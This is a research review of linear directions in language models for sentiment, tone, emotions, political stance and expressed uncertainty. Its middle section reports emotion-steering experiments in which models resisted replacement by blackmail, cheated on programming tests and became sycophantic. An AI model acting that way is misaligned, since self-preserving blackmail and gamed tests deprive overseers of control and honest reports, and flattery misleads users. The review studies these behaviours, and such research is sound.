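The direction also tracked sentiment in text unlike the template. Tigges and colleagues took the 0.1% of tokens in ordinary web text with the highest projections and the 0.1% with the lowest, and asked GPT-4 to label their sentiment. The labels matched the direction in 78% to 89% of cases, depending on the method. The projection also changed with context. In "Don't doubt it", the projection of "doubt" started negative and had become positive by layer 10. The projection flipped in 78% to 100% of 27 such examples.

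An experiment on Pythia 1.4B tested whether the model uses the direction. It swapped projections onto the direction between positive and negative reviews and counted how often the model's verdict flipped. The figures are for the best layer.

| Direction | Template reviews | Real film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 100% | 53.5% |
| Logistic probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference in means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
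| Random | 0% | 0.6% |

The difference in means had a real effect on the template but changed only about one in six verdicts on actual reviews. The search did better, as expected of a method that optimises the output.

Ablation had a larger effect. Tigges and colleagues took reviews that Pythia 2.8B had classified correctly and removed the direction from every token at every layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Guessing gives 50%, so the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Removing random directions changed almost nothing. Removing the direction only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, nearly half the total loss. Apparently the model collects the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation that follows it, which is one reason the choice of token matters so much.

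These experiments concern a reviewer's verdict on a film, which can be expressed in a formal or casual tone. Tigges and colleagues also doubted that they had found a single universal direction. The direction they found might be only the first principal component of several more specific directions.

### Sentiment crossed with tone

An October 2026 study, *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, tested that doubt with a crossed design. It used GPT-4o to invent everyday events, such as a restaurant changing its reservation times, each with a good and a bad outcome. GPT-4o then described each outcome in four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and for four audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers). After filtering, 221 events remained, which gave 3,536 short texts at eight versions per outcome. One human checker compared 40 pairs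 that differed in tone and 40 that differed in audience, and identified the intended version every time.

The researchers ran the texts through three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma. For each event and version, they subtracted the activation of the bad-outcome text from that of the good-outcome text. They averaged these differences over 155 training events to get a shared sentiment direction, then tested it on 33 other events.

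The average good-minus-bad difference for the test events had a cosine similarity of 0.953 to 0.975 with the shared direction, depending on the model and the choice of token. Individual differences matched the direction much less closely. It typically accounted for only 17% to 30% of their squared length, which corresponds to an angle of 57 to 65 degrees. The high similarity of the average is therefore weaker evidence for a single sentiment direction than it appears.

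Both results can be true because averaging cancels whatever varies from case to case. Write each difference as a shared part of length *s* along the direction **b**, plus a remainder **e**ᵢ at a right angle to it:

$$\boldsymbol{\Delta}_i = s\,\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{e}_i$$

If the remainders are unrelated to one another, averaging *n* differences leaves the shared part at full length and divides the squared length of the remainder by *n*. Let *p* be the share of a single difference's squared length that lies along **b**. The cosine similarity between the average and **b** is then

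$$\cos=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{1-p}{p\,n}}}$$

With *p* at 20%, the cosine rises quickly:

| Differences averaged | Cosine with the shared direction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.85 |
| 33 | 0.94 |
| 132 | 0.99 |

The test averages for tone covered 33 events in four tones, or 132 differences. Different versions of one event probably have similar remainders, so the effective number of differences is between 33 and 132. The reported cosines fall in the range the formula predicts for those numbers. With enough cases, almost any shared part will produce a high cosine. A direction that held 1% of each difference would still have a cosine of 0.995 with an average over 10,000 of them.

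Good and bad outcomes may still separate well along **b**, as formal and casual texts did in the earlier invented example with a shared part and context-specific parts. But moving an activation along **b** reproduces only a small part of what changes when a bad outcome becomes a good one.

### What the remainder contains

The remainder might only reflect the peculiarities of each event. To check, the researchers removed the shared direction and averaged what was left for each tone over the training events. They then matched each test remainder to the closest of the four averages. As a baseline, they shuffled the tone labels within each event. Accuracy with the real labels exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled results by 11 to 36 percentage points for tone and by 5 to 33 for audience.

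This result is about how tone and sentiment interact. Both texts in a pair have the same tone, so the subtraction removes anything the tone adds equally to both. It leaves the way the tone changes the difference between good and bad. Some of that change is probably due to vocabulary, since an enthusiastic writer may call a good outcome "fantastic" where a restrained one calls it "satisfactory". Shuffling the labels cannot rule this out, but a comparison with word counts would have helped.

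The researchers also erased the three dimensions that best captured the differences between tones, which left 46% to 54% of the tone pattern in the test events. Erasing three random dimensions left all of it, and erasing three dimensions fitted to shuffled labels left 97% to 98%. They erased the dimensions from stored activations after the model had finished running, so the result confirms that the pattern is reproducible but doesn't show that the model uses it.

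### Steering the tone and keeping the news

The same study's steering experiment concerns tone itself. For each tone, the researchers averaged the difference between its activations and the mean over all four tones for the same event and outcome, then removed any component along the shared sentiment direction. Every comparison is between versions of the same event, so subject matter can't explain the result, whereas it could when classifiers told novels apart.

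Researchers asked Llama 3 for a sentence in one tone while pushing its activations towards another. GPT-4o then compared pairs of unlabelled outputs and chose the one closer to the target tone. It chose the steered output in 92.8% of 608 comparisons with four alternatives: no steering, a random direction, a third tone and the opposite tone. Claude Sonnet 5 chose it in 93.6% of the same pairs. The steered output still described the requested outcome, good or bad, in 150 of 152 cases (98.7%).

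Formality gave the cleanest results. The push from casual to formal won all 160 comparisons, and the push from formal to casual won 158. The push from enthusiastic to restrained was less specific and lost 9 of 32 comparisons with a push towards a third tone.

The added vectors were large, each about 0.78 times as long as the activation it altered (converted from the study's units). The result is therefore weaker evidence about what happens at the strengths that ordinary prompts produce.

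The formality direction also passed a small test on human writing. One person wrote 20 pairs of sentences, each with a formal and a casual version, about ten events that the researchers had not used to compute the direction. The direction correctly ranked the formal sentence above the casual one in 18 pairs. Random directions got about 10 pairs right on average, and 0.45% of them got at least 18. If each pair were an independent coin toss, the chance of getting 18 or more right would be only 0.02%. Random directions reach 18 more often than that because the pairs resemble one another, so a direction that gets one right tends to get others right too.

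### Emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied a much larger set of feelings in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They started with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 stories in total. Each story was about a character with that emotion and did not use the word or its direct synonyms.

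They averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be clear. They then averaged over all the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean over all 171 emotions to get that emotion's vector. The "sad" vector therefore describes how sad stories differ from other emotional stories, not from neutral text.

Such a vector can still include confounds. Stories about nostalgic characters might, for example, have longer sentences. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the principal components **p**₁, **p**₂ and so on that explained half of the variance there. Those components should reflect topic, syntax and format rather than emotion. They removed them from each emotion vector **v**:

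$$\mathbf{v}'=\mathbf{v}-\sum_k(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{p}_k)\,\mathbf{p}_k$$

This procedure made the readings less noisy, but the main findings held without it. It can't remove a confound that varies among emotional stories but not in neutral dialogue.

Their best evidence that the emotion vectors respond to more than vocabulary comes from prompts that differ only in a number. In one, a user reports taking some amount of Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose from safe to dangerous, the model's activations shifted along the emotion vectors, with "afraid" rising. In another version, the user feels great, no longer has any pain and asks for help getting more Tylenol. At the digit that distinguishes 1,000 mg from 8,000 mg, the early layers showed no clear difference. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, especially just before the reply.

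The vector seems to track the emotion that fits the situation, which matters for what the model is about to write. It doesn't track the tone of the message or the feeling the user describes, since the user's tone is equally cheerful in both versions and the user describes no fear in either.

### Preferences, behaviour and visible tone

Sofroniew and colleagues next measured the model's preferences among 64 activities, ranging from helpful to harmful. They had it choose between two activities at a time and turned the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. The activation of the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity had a correlation of 0.71 with the activity's score, and the correlation for the "hostile" vector was −0.74.

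They then steered on the tokens describing half of the activities, with a push half as long as a typical activation. "Blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, those changes would turn an even choice into a 77% and a 15% preference. Across 35 emotions, the size of the steering effect had a correlation of 0.85 with the original correlation between emotion and preference. (Pleasant and unpleasant emotions differ in both respects, so a single axis from good to bad might account for much of this.)

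Smaller pushes changed behaviour too. In one test scenario, an AI assistant learns that a company is about to replace it and that the responsible executive is having an affair. An earlier version of the model used blackmail in 22% of runs. A push towards "desperate", one-twentieth as long as a typical activation, raised the rate to 72%, while an equal push towards "calm" lowered it to zero. On programming tasks with no honest solution, steering from the least to the most desperate setting raised the cheating rate from about 5% to about 70%.

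The effect on tone did not always match the effect on behaviour. In one programming task, pushing the model's activations towards "desperate" made it cheat without visible emotion in its text. Pushing them away from "calm" also made it cheat, but its text was full of capital letters and interruptions such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."

In general, steering towards happy, loving or calm also increased sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and steering away from them increased harshness. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model politely disagreed. It called the user's ability a gift when steered towards "loving" and replied more bluntly when steered away from it. Steering a model's tone can therefore also change what it says about a claim.

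### A passing emotion or a lasting mood?

Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion vectors did not stay active the way sadness stays with a person who reads a cheerful sentence after receiving terrible news. When a story mentioned a calm person and then an anxious one, the vector for each person's emotion became active again in later layers whenever the text referred back to that person. In conversations, the vectors mostly matched the user's emotion during the user's message and the assistant's during the reply.

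The vectors start to reflect the emotional tone of the reply just before the model begins writing it. At the last token before the reply, their activations had a correlation of 0.87 with those in the reply, compared with 0.59 for activations at the end of the user's message. Studies that record the final token of a chat prompt may therefore be measuring the tone of the coming answer rather than that of the prompt.

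Sofroniew and colleagues also searched directly for a lasting state. They generated dialogues in which a character had an emotion but might hide it, write a story or discuss something neutral. A classifier trained to name the character's emotion, out of 15, was right 39% to 83% of the time on held-out dialogues, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But on natural documents, the passages with the highest scores had little discernible emotional content, and the activations were very weak. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that the classifier had overfitted to quirks of the generated dialogues.

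This result is a reason to be cautious about held-out accuracy, since every test dialogue came from the same generator as the training dialogues. It doesn't prove that no lasting state exists, because the model might encode one non-linearly or retrieve information from earlier tokens when needed. Sofroniew and colleagues call the influence of these vectors on behaviour "functional emotions", and draw no conclusion about whether the model feels anything.

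Researchers found separate vectors for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion. The two vectors for the same emotion were nearly at right angles. Neither set was specific to the user or the assistant, and replacing those roles with two generic characters gave similar vectors.

### What replicated in open models

Other researchers soon repeated parts of this work on models whose weights are public. The arrangement of the vectors has replicated best. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first principal component of the 171 vectors correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (valence), and the second correlated at 0.66 with ratings of how intense it is (arousal). *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports valence correlations of 0.83 in Gemma 4 E4B and 0.76 in Apertus 8B. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* found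 both dimensions in three more models by comparing distances between emotions.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) used a model with no assistant training. The accompanying data release, *Gemma Emotion Vectors*, identifies it as Gemma 2 27B. The valence correlation was 0.72, so assistant training is not necessary for this arrangement. The arousal correlation reached 0.67, but only in late layers and with all 171 emotions, and Hollowell does not count it as replicated. In *Gemotions*, a replication on Gemma 4 31B, valence was the main axis at all 11 layers tested. The second axis ran from stubborn and vindictive to serene and nostalgic, which is not quite arousal.

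A valence axis is weak evidence of anything beyond word meaning. Sofroniew and colleagues themselves expected that a simple word-vector model might produce one, and Hollowell found much of the arrangement already present in Gemma's token embeddings, before the first layer. Hollowell also found that at least 52% of the emotion vectors were most active on tokens that express no concept on their own. This makes it risky to interpret a vector from its top examples, although Tigges and colleagues' work on commas suggests that such tokens can store real information.

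*Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) repeated the more demanding tests on Llama 3.1 8B. The vectors identified the intended emotion in 9 of 12 situations that implied it without naming it. When only a number in the prompt changed, such as a dose, 19 of 24 trends had the expected direction. The correlations with preferences were also close to the originals, at 0.70 for "content" and −0.71 for "hostile".

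The steering result did not replicate in Llama. The effects of steering had a correlation of −0.962 with the original preference correlations, compared with 0.85 in Claude, so pleasant emotions tended to lower the scores of the steered activities. Hong argues that the strong correlation confirms a causal structure, and that pleasant emotions mainly make Llama reject unsafe activities. But the effects were tiny. Steering with "content" lowered the scores by 4.6 points, which changes an even choice by less than one percentage point. The sign also depended on the activities chosen. In an earlier run with fewer categories, "grateful" had a slightly positive effect. Hong steered at only one layer, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues used several, which may account for some of the difference in size.

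The blackmail result is also uncertain outside Claude. In *Gemotions*, Gemma 4 31B blackmailed in 86% of unsteered runs. Adding the "desperate" direction gave 89%, adding "calm" gave 82% and subtracting "calm" gave 91%. These rates are in the expected order, but with 100 runs per condition, even the largest gap could plausibly be due to chance. The link to sycophancy has replicated better. *The Geometry of Yes* reports that steering towards positive emotions increased sycophancy in both Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B.

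### Word directions and human ratings

In most of these experiments, a language model wrote the texts, which were labelled according to the instructions it was given. Human ratings provide an independent check. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, used a survey in which people had rated 301 words on 28 scales, such as kind to cruel and soft to hard. For each scale, they took ten pairs of opposites from the model's table of word vectors and averaged the differences between them to get a direction. They then compared each word's position along that direction with its human rating.

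The correlations ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 in three sizes of Gemma 3. The scales also overlapped in the model much as they did in the survey. Words that people rate as soft also tend to be rated as kind, and the directions for related scales like these tended to have higher cosine similarities. Across all pairs of scales, the cosine similarities between directions correlated at 0.76 with the correlations in the survey. Three principal components captured 40% to 55% of the variation in the model's scores. The first ran from bad to good, the second from bland to vivid, and the third roughly from calm to active. In the survey, the second ran from weak to strong.

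The correlations with human ratings depend on the choice of geometry. They fell by about a fifth when Kozlowski and colleagues evened out the variances of the word vectors, as Park and colleagues do for their causal inner product. If people do associate kindness with softness, pushing the two directions towards a right angle removes some of the meaning.

Moving a word along one direction also changed the model's answers about other directions. For example, moving "winter" towards "beautiful" made the model more likely to associate it with "kind". These side effects grew with the cosine similarity between the two directions, reaching about 10 percentage points in the smallest model. This pattern is much more regular than the one Ong and colleagues found when they steered whole replies, possibly because choosing between two opposites for a single word is a simpler task.

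All of this concerns the connotations of words outside any context. A writer can use the connotations of "kind" and "cruel" to set a tone, but the same words can appear in a sarcastic or neutral sentence.

### A thousand concepts, including formality

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) extended the story method to 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts. Most of the pairs are not tones, but one is formality versus casualness. For each story, a language model wrote a common setting and then two versions, one for each concept in the pair. This design is better controlled than the one for emotions, where each story stood alone. The set contains about two million stories in five languages and ten genres. The researchers tested the resulting differences in means on six models with 8 or 9 billion parameters.

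The size of the project makes it possible to see how many examples a direction needs:

| Stories per concept | Typical AUC on new stories | Typical cosine between directions from separate sets |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |

Eight stories per concept were enough to classify new stories quite well, but two different sets of eight would have given quite different directions. With 500 stories in each set, the cosine between the two directions was above 0.99. When Scherbakov and colleagues left out one language, genre or story-writing model and tested the directions on it, the typical AUC was still at least 0.993.

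They then searched large samples of real chats and web pages for the texts that scored highest on each concept, and had another model check up to 128 candidates for each end of the scale. Every concept pair had at least one confirmed example in every model family, and between 920 and 953 pairs, depending on the family, had at least 64. Formality versus casualness was among the pairs with the most. The results show that the directions can be used to find some real examples, but not how many they miss. The method also favours common properties, because a random web page is far more likely to be formal than to describe a memory error.

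*A Universal Vibe?* (2026) tested whether informality has the same representation across languages. It used features from sparse autoencoders to make a model's text in nine languages more formal or informal. Some of these languages, including Amharic and Georgian, were not used to find the features. About 90% of the outputs stayed in the original language.

Most outputs that did change language switched to English, and these switches were more common when the push was towards informality. The paper attributes them to a bias towards English in the model's output vocabulary. A formality direction computed from prompts in several languages could have a similar bias if the casual prompts contained more English slang than the formal ones.

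## What has been found for stance?

Most research on stance directions concerns American politics, and its labels usually record a speaker's political side rather than the speaker's view of a particular target. American conservatives generally oppose gun control and favour tighter border controls, so making a text more conservative turns it against the first and in favour of the second. A direction from liberal to conservative therefore can't also be a direction from against to for.

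### Lawmakers' names and voting records

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, asked three 7-billion-parameter models to write a statement by each of 552 American politicians, nearly all of them members of the 2019–2021 Congress. The prompts contained little except the politician's name. They labeled each politician with a DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists compute from roll-call votes on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

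They fitted a linear probe to the output of each attention head (1,024 in Llama 2) and tested each probe on politicians not used for fitting. In each model, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the true scores, compared with about 0.15 for shuffled labels. Non-linear probes did at most slightly better.

Party alone accounts for much of that correlation. Suppose that the parties are equally large and that every Democrat's score lies to the left of every Republican's, which is nearly true of that Congress. If a probe always gets the party right, and its rank correlation with the scores within each party is ρ_w, then the overall correlation is

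$$\rho=\frac{3}{4}+\frac{\rho_w}{4}$$

A probe that ordered the members of each party at random would still reach an overall correlation of 0.75. On these assumptions, an overall correlation of 0.85 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4 within each party. The models seem to represent differences between members of the same party, but much less precisely than the overall correlation suggests.

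The probes also worked on names they were not fitted to. Kim and colleagues prompted the models to write as each of 400 news outlets and applied the lawmaker probes unchanged. The predictions had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 with published ratings of the outlets' slant. This rules out a probe that merely recovers memorised voting scores, though it may still depend on what the model associates with a famous name. (Nourji (2026) extends the method to the European Parliament, where a probe can't rely on a simple split between two parties.)

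To steer the models, the researchers added the probes' weights to the most predictive heads while the models wrote 1,134 short statements on nine issues. GPT-4o rated the slant of each statement, and its ratings agreed closely with those of ten people on a sample of 21 statements. With at least 64 heads altered, the correlation between steering strength and slant was 0.61 in Llama 2 and just under 0.4 in the other two models. The effect was positive for all nine issues and most reliable for immigration and abortion.

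Changing the political slant of a model's output does not always change its stance. One test used a nuclear energy law that was newer than Llama 2's training data. Outputs steered to the left supported the law as a step towards an equitable response to climate change, while outputs steered to the right supported it as a way to reduce dependence on Russia and China.

### Tweets and party labels

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used what politicians wrote instead of their names. She ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through Llama 3.1 8B and trained a logistic probe at each layer to predict the author's party from the last token's activation. The AUC was 0.53 to 0.70 in the earliest layers and had passed 0.92 by layer 14. At layer 18, where she later steered the model, it was 0.945, or 0.935 in cross-validation. When prompted to name the author's party, the model was right 64.4%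 of the time.

Tam interprets the rise in accuracy across layers as the model forming an abstract political representation. But as with the excerpts from novels, accuracy would also rise if later layers only collected information at the last token about words typical of each party.

The difference in means at layer 18 had an AUC of only 0.715, compared with 0.945 for the probe. Uneven noise alone can produce such a gap, as it did in the earlier two-number example, and the probe also scores each tweet along a single direction. The gap therefore doesn't imply that the representation is multidimensional, though Tam takes it as a sign that it is.

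Suppose the party averages differ equally along two axes with independent, bell-shaped noise. The noise variance on one axis must then be about 26 times that on the other for the difference in means to have an AUC of 0.715 and the best classifier 0.935. That ratio isn't extreme for a space of 4,096 dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker found similar gaps for truthfulness and sentiment, and closed them by correcting a single direction for noise.

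Tam's sparse autoencoders give better evidence that the party direction combines several things. Among the ten features with the largest weights at layer 18, one responded to tweets about voting rights and democracy, and the 30 examples that activated it most were all by Democrats. Another responded to attacks on the administration over the tax authority, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and its top 30 examples were all by Republicans.

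### Is party the same as stance?

Those features also suggest why a direction fitted to party labels may not encode stance. Democrats may simply tweet about voting rights more often than Republicans. Any such difference in topic, vocabulary or tone would become part of the direction, as with formality and business topics. A member's habits can also predict her party, for example if she ends every tweet with the same hashtag and her tweets appear in both the training and test sets.

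The feature for attacks on the administration suggests another confound, because opposition parties attack the administration whichever party is in power. The tweets run from 2016 to 2023, so a researcher could check for this by fitting a probe to tweets from Trump's presidency and testing it on tweets from Biden's.

A high AUC is also hard to interpret without knowing what the words alone would give. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes placing each probe score between a floor, which is what simple features of the input can predict, and a ceiling, which is what the whole input can predict:

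$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{probe}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

Garg mainly uses the share of variance explained, but the same arithmetic works for AUC. Suppose a perfect reader of the tweets would reach 0.95 (this ceiling and the two floors below are invented). If word counts alone reached 0.90, Tam's 0.935 would cover 70% of the 0.05 gap between floor and ceiling. If word counts reached only 0.60, Tam's result would cover 96% of a 0.35 gap, which would be much stronger evidence that the model computes something beyond vocabulary. When Garg applied text-only floors to four influential studies of language models, some of the claims held up, but the text itself largely explained others.

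A more direct test would use tweets about a single bill by members who broke with their party. Tweets by a Republican who supported the bill should have projections similar to those of Democrats who supported it if the direction encodes stance towards the bill, and similar to those of other Republicans if it encodes party.

### What changed when Tam steered

Tam pushed activations along the probe's direction for 150 prompts on contested issues, using pushes 15% to 30% as long as the activation. She also tried removing the direction. She reports reversed positions, shifts in register, and invented attributions. The table gives the position taken in the completions she prints for four policies.

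| Start of the sentence | Pushed left | Pushed right | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would | For | Against | Against |
| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would | For | Against | Mixed |
| Repealing Obamacare would | Against | Against | Against |
| Packing the Supreme Court would be | Against | Mixed | Against |

The positions on Medicare and the minimum wage reversed as expected. The Obamacare sentence opposed repeal whether the push was to the left or the right, and only the register changed. The left-leaning version quoted a Democratic politician, while the right-leaning one cited medical associations. The push to the left also produced opposition to packing the court, a proposal associated with Democrats.

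The invented attributions usually matched the political side the model was pushed toward. Even the weakest push to the right made the model attribute a warning about a "massive tax increase" to Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman. Tam could find no source for such statements. However, the model also invented a newspaper byline when the direction was removed, so the pushes can't be the only cause of the inventions.

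The direction affected answers to some prompts that involved no policy to support or oppose. When asked for the best places to move to, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle after a push to the left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha and other affordable cities after a push to the right. Its recommendations for cars and home energy showed no partisan shift. These results fit a direction for cultural affiliation better than one for stance. Scoring the answers to all 150 prompts, and comparing them with answers after random pushes of the same length, would give stronger evidence than selected examples.

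### Why removing the direction worked unevenly

Removing the direction gave a neutral description of the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, but other completions still leaned left or right. Tam offers three explanations, which could all be true. The model may generally lean left, with that bias spread throughout its weights. Partisanship may occupy several dimensions, and she removed only one. Or later layers may restore the signal from redundant copies.

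A general lean to the left can't explain why the Medicare sentence came out conservative. Either of the other explanations could, but so could the way she removed the direction. Tam set the projection to zero, whereas a logistic probe is undecided where

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a}+b=0$$

Zero is therefore the neutral point only if the constant *b* is zero. Otherwise, the intervention moves every activation to the same point on one party's side. She also removed the probe's weight vector, which can differ from the direction between the parties' average activations, so part of the difference between those averages probably remained. Before assuming extra dimensions, one could test both possibilities by setting the projection to the midpoint between the parties and also removing the difference in means.

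### More than one left and right

Other evidence suggests that a single political axis is too simple. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides left and right into four dimensions: equality versus markets, global versus national interests, liberty versus authority, and progress versus tradition. The researchers had GPT-4o write left- and right-leaning statements about news headlines, then computed vectors for each dimension in eight models.

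One study of Llama 3 8B used principal components to compute a vector for economic equality, which it classes as left-wing, and one for civil authority, which it classes as right-wing. The correlation between them was 0.85 at layer 8 and −0.17 at layer 28. The study concludes that the model confuses parts of left and right at first and separates them later. But the activations for left and right statements hardly differ in the early layers, so the early vectors may mostly reflect noise, which can make unrelated directions look similar.

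The test on new statements is more convincing. Probes for the separate dimensions remained accurate, while a probe for a single left–right axis did worse. However, the new statements were not fully independent, because some came from the political quiz used to define the dimensions.

A political direction's associations can also depend on the role the model is playing. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, placed 9,493 common words on a liberal–conservative axis and a good–bad axis in Llama 3.1 8B, and recomputed both axes for each role. With no instructions, the words' positions on the two axes were unrelated (a correlation of 0.02). Words on the liberal side tended to be on the good side when the model was answering as a liberal Democrat (a correlation of 0.75), and words on the conservative side did when it was answering as a conservative Republican (0.79). The changes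 were similar across eight models. In models playing these roles, probes for truth and morality trained without any role gave politically slanted ratings of controversial statements.

### Steering in other languages

In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) tested whether political directions carry over between languages. They computed steering vectors as differences in mean activations between liberal and conservative texts in English. They then used the vectors to steer Llama 3.1 8B on the Political Compass Test, a set of 62 propositions, in English, Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. The vectors shifted the model's political position in all five languages. Because the test contains both left-wing and right-wing propositions, a general push towards "agree" would not have this effect.

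The side effects varied widely by language. At a medium strength, steering towards the liberal side raised the average number of useless answers from 0.6 to 32.8 in Turkish, but only from 0 to 1.1 in Slovenian and from 0 to 1.4 in English. The English direction clearly has some effect in other languages, but where the model stops answering so many questions, as it did in Turkish, its new position on the compass is a poor measure of its stance.

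### Expressed and actual uncertainty

Another kind of stance, epistemic stance, is how sure speakers sound of their own claims. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) distinguish the doubt a model expresses from its uncertainty about the answer.

They define verbal uncertainty as one minus the probability that a listener would assign to a claim after hearing the answer. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" therefore has more of it than "Bournemouth". In practice, another language model scores the answers. For the model's actual uncertainty, they sample several answers to the same question and group those with the same meaning. With *p*ₖ as the share of answers in group *k*, the semantic entropy is

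$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

Semantic entropy, *H*, is 0 if every answer means the same thing and 0.69 if the answers are split evenly between two meanings. A model that always answers "Bournemouth" in hesitant wording has high verbal uncertainty and low semantic entropy. Verbal uncertainty is low and semantic entropy is high if the model gives a different town each time in confident wording.

Across three sets of trivia questions, the two measures had an average correlation of only 0.34 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.28 in Mistral 7B. Part of the mismatch arises because semantic entropy is zero for a model that always answers "I don't know", although such a model is plainly uncertain. Ji and colleagues acknowledge this artefact. It probably matters most for the question set on which Llama declined to answer 43% of the time and the correlation was 0.05.

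For each of three question sets, the direction was the average activation for questions the model answered hesitantly minus the average for those it answered confidently. In the middle and later layers, the three directions were very similar, and a direction computed from one set could raise or lower expressed doubt on the others. Greater expressed doubt thus corresponds to a shift in much the same direction across many unrelated claims, a consistency that no study of political positions has shown as clearly.

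However, the two groups contain different questions, and the hesitant answers probably come from harder questions. The direction may therefore also encode the model's actual uncertainty or the obscurity of the subject. A crossed design would include confident and hesitant answers at each level of semantic entropy.

The researchers also used the direction to bring the expressed doubt closer to the semantic entropy. In Llama, the average correlation rose to 0.55, and the share of confident false answers fell from 32.4% to 22.3%. Correct answers fell only from 48.5% to 46.4%, which suggests that the intervention changed the model's expression more than its factual knowledge. The drawback was that refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%.

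### Changing only the target

If a direction computed from messages about bus lanes encodes being in favour of something, it should also rank supportive messages above opposing ones for unrelated targets. Those targets should include both left-wing and right-wing causes, so that a direction that encodes political leaning can't pass the test.

The projection should also reverse when only the target changes. To test this, a researcher can follow the earlier sentence "Move the motorway money to the buses" with a question about the writer's view of either the buses or the motorway, and record the activation at the end of the question. The sentence is identical in both cases, so its topic, vocabulary, tone and author can't explain a difference between the two projections.

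The words "buses" and "motorway" in the question still could, so the test needs a mirror image, such as "Move the bus money to the motorway". Let *s*(*x*, *t*) be the projection for sentence *x* and target *t*, with *x*₁ as the original sentence and *x*₂ as its mirror image. The researcher then computes

$$D=\big[s(x_1,\text{buses})-s(x_1,\text{motorway})\big]-\big[s(x_2,\text{buses})-s(x_2,\text{motorway})\big]$$

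If each projection is the sum of a sentence effect, a target effect, and *k* for support or −*k* for opposition, then the sentence and target effects cancel and *D* = 4*k*. A party direction should give a value near zero, because the writer's party doesn't depend on which target the question names. The sentences also need varied wording, since a direction for "the thing that receives the money" would pass the test in this example.

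No study appears to have run this test on a language model's activations. The closest study is *Advising or Convincing?*, which used 220 questions with two opposing answers each, on subjects from student debt to software. It first made each model choose a side, then presented a user who leaned towards one. The probes predicted whether the user's view matched the model's choice. On public policy questions, a probe for Ministral 14B was right 88% of the time, compared with a baseline of 53%.

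Probes trained on one subject area also worked on the others, although their directions differed. As with truthfulness, probes can transfer well even when the cosine similarity between their directions is low.

When a user wanted help thinking through a question, pushing Qwen3.8-27B's activations against the model's own side made its replies favour the other side. On a scale from −4 to 4, the replies moved from 1.29 in favour of the model's side to 1.76 against it. A random push of the same size did not reverse the replies, and removing the direction left them unchanged. When the prompt asked the model to argue for a given side, the same push had almost no effect, so whether the model uses the direction depends on the request.

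Unlike the target swap, which changes what a fixed text is about, this experiment changes the user's position on a fixed question. It also measures agreement with the model rather than support for a target. Labelling the same prompts "for" and "against" could hide the signal from a linear probe, as happened in Othello when pieces were labelled "black" and "white" instead of "mine" and "yours".

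## When does a direction count as carrying meaning?

Smoke carries information about fire because the two usually occur together. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) explains that the philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished such natural information from representation, which requires a state to play a content-bearing role in a system's own processing. A direction that separates formal from casual prompts on held-out data carries information about formality. Saying that the direction means "formal" is a stronger claim, and philosophers disagree about how much stronger.

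### Why information is not enough

Most accounts use mutual information, the amount by which a reading reduces uncertainty about a label. Suppose half of the prompts are formal, and a threshold on the projection classifies 90% of each group correctly. The label starts with one bit of uncertainty, and the reading removes 0.53 bits. A threshold that misclassified 90% of each group would also remove 0.53 bits, because reversing its classifications would make 90% of them correct. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish a correct reading from a mistaken one.

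The information that activity carries also doesn't settle what the activity represents. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the example of people who see faces in electrical outlets. If a brain area responded to these outlets exactly as it does to faces, its activity would carry reliable information about "faces or face-like objects", and it would never be wrong about that. We can call its response to an outlet a mistake only if we have some reason to think the area's job is to detect faces.

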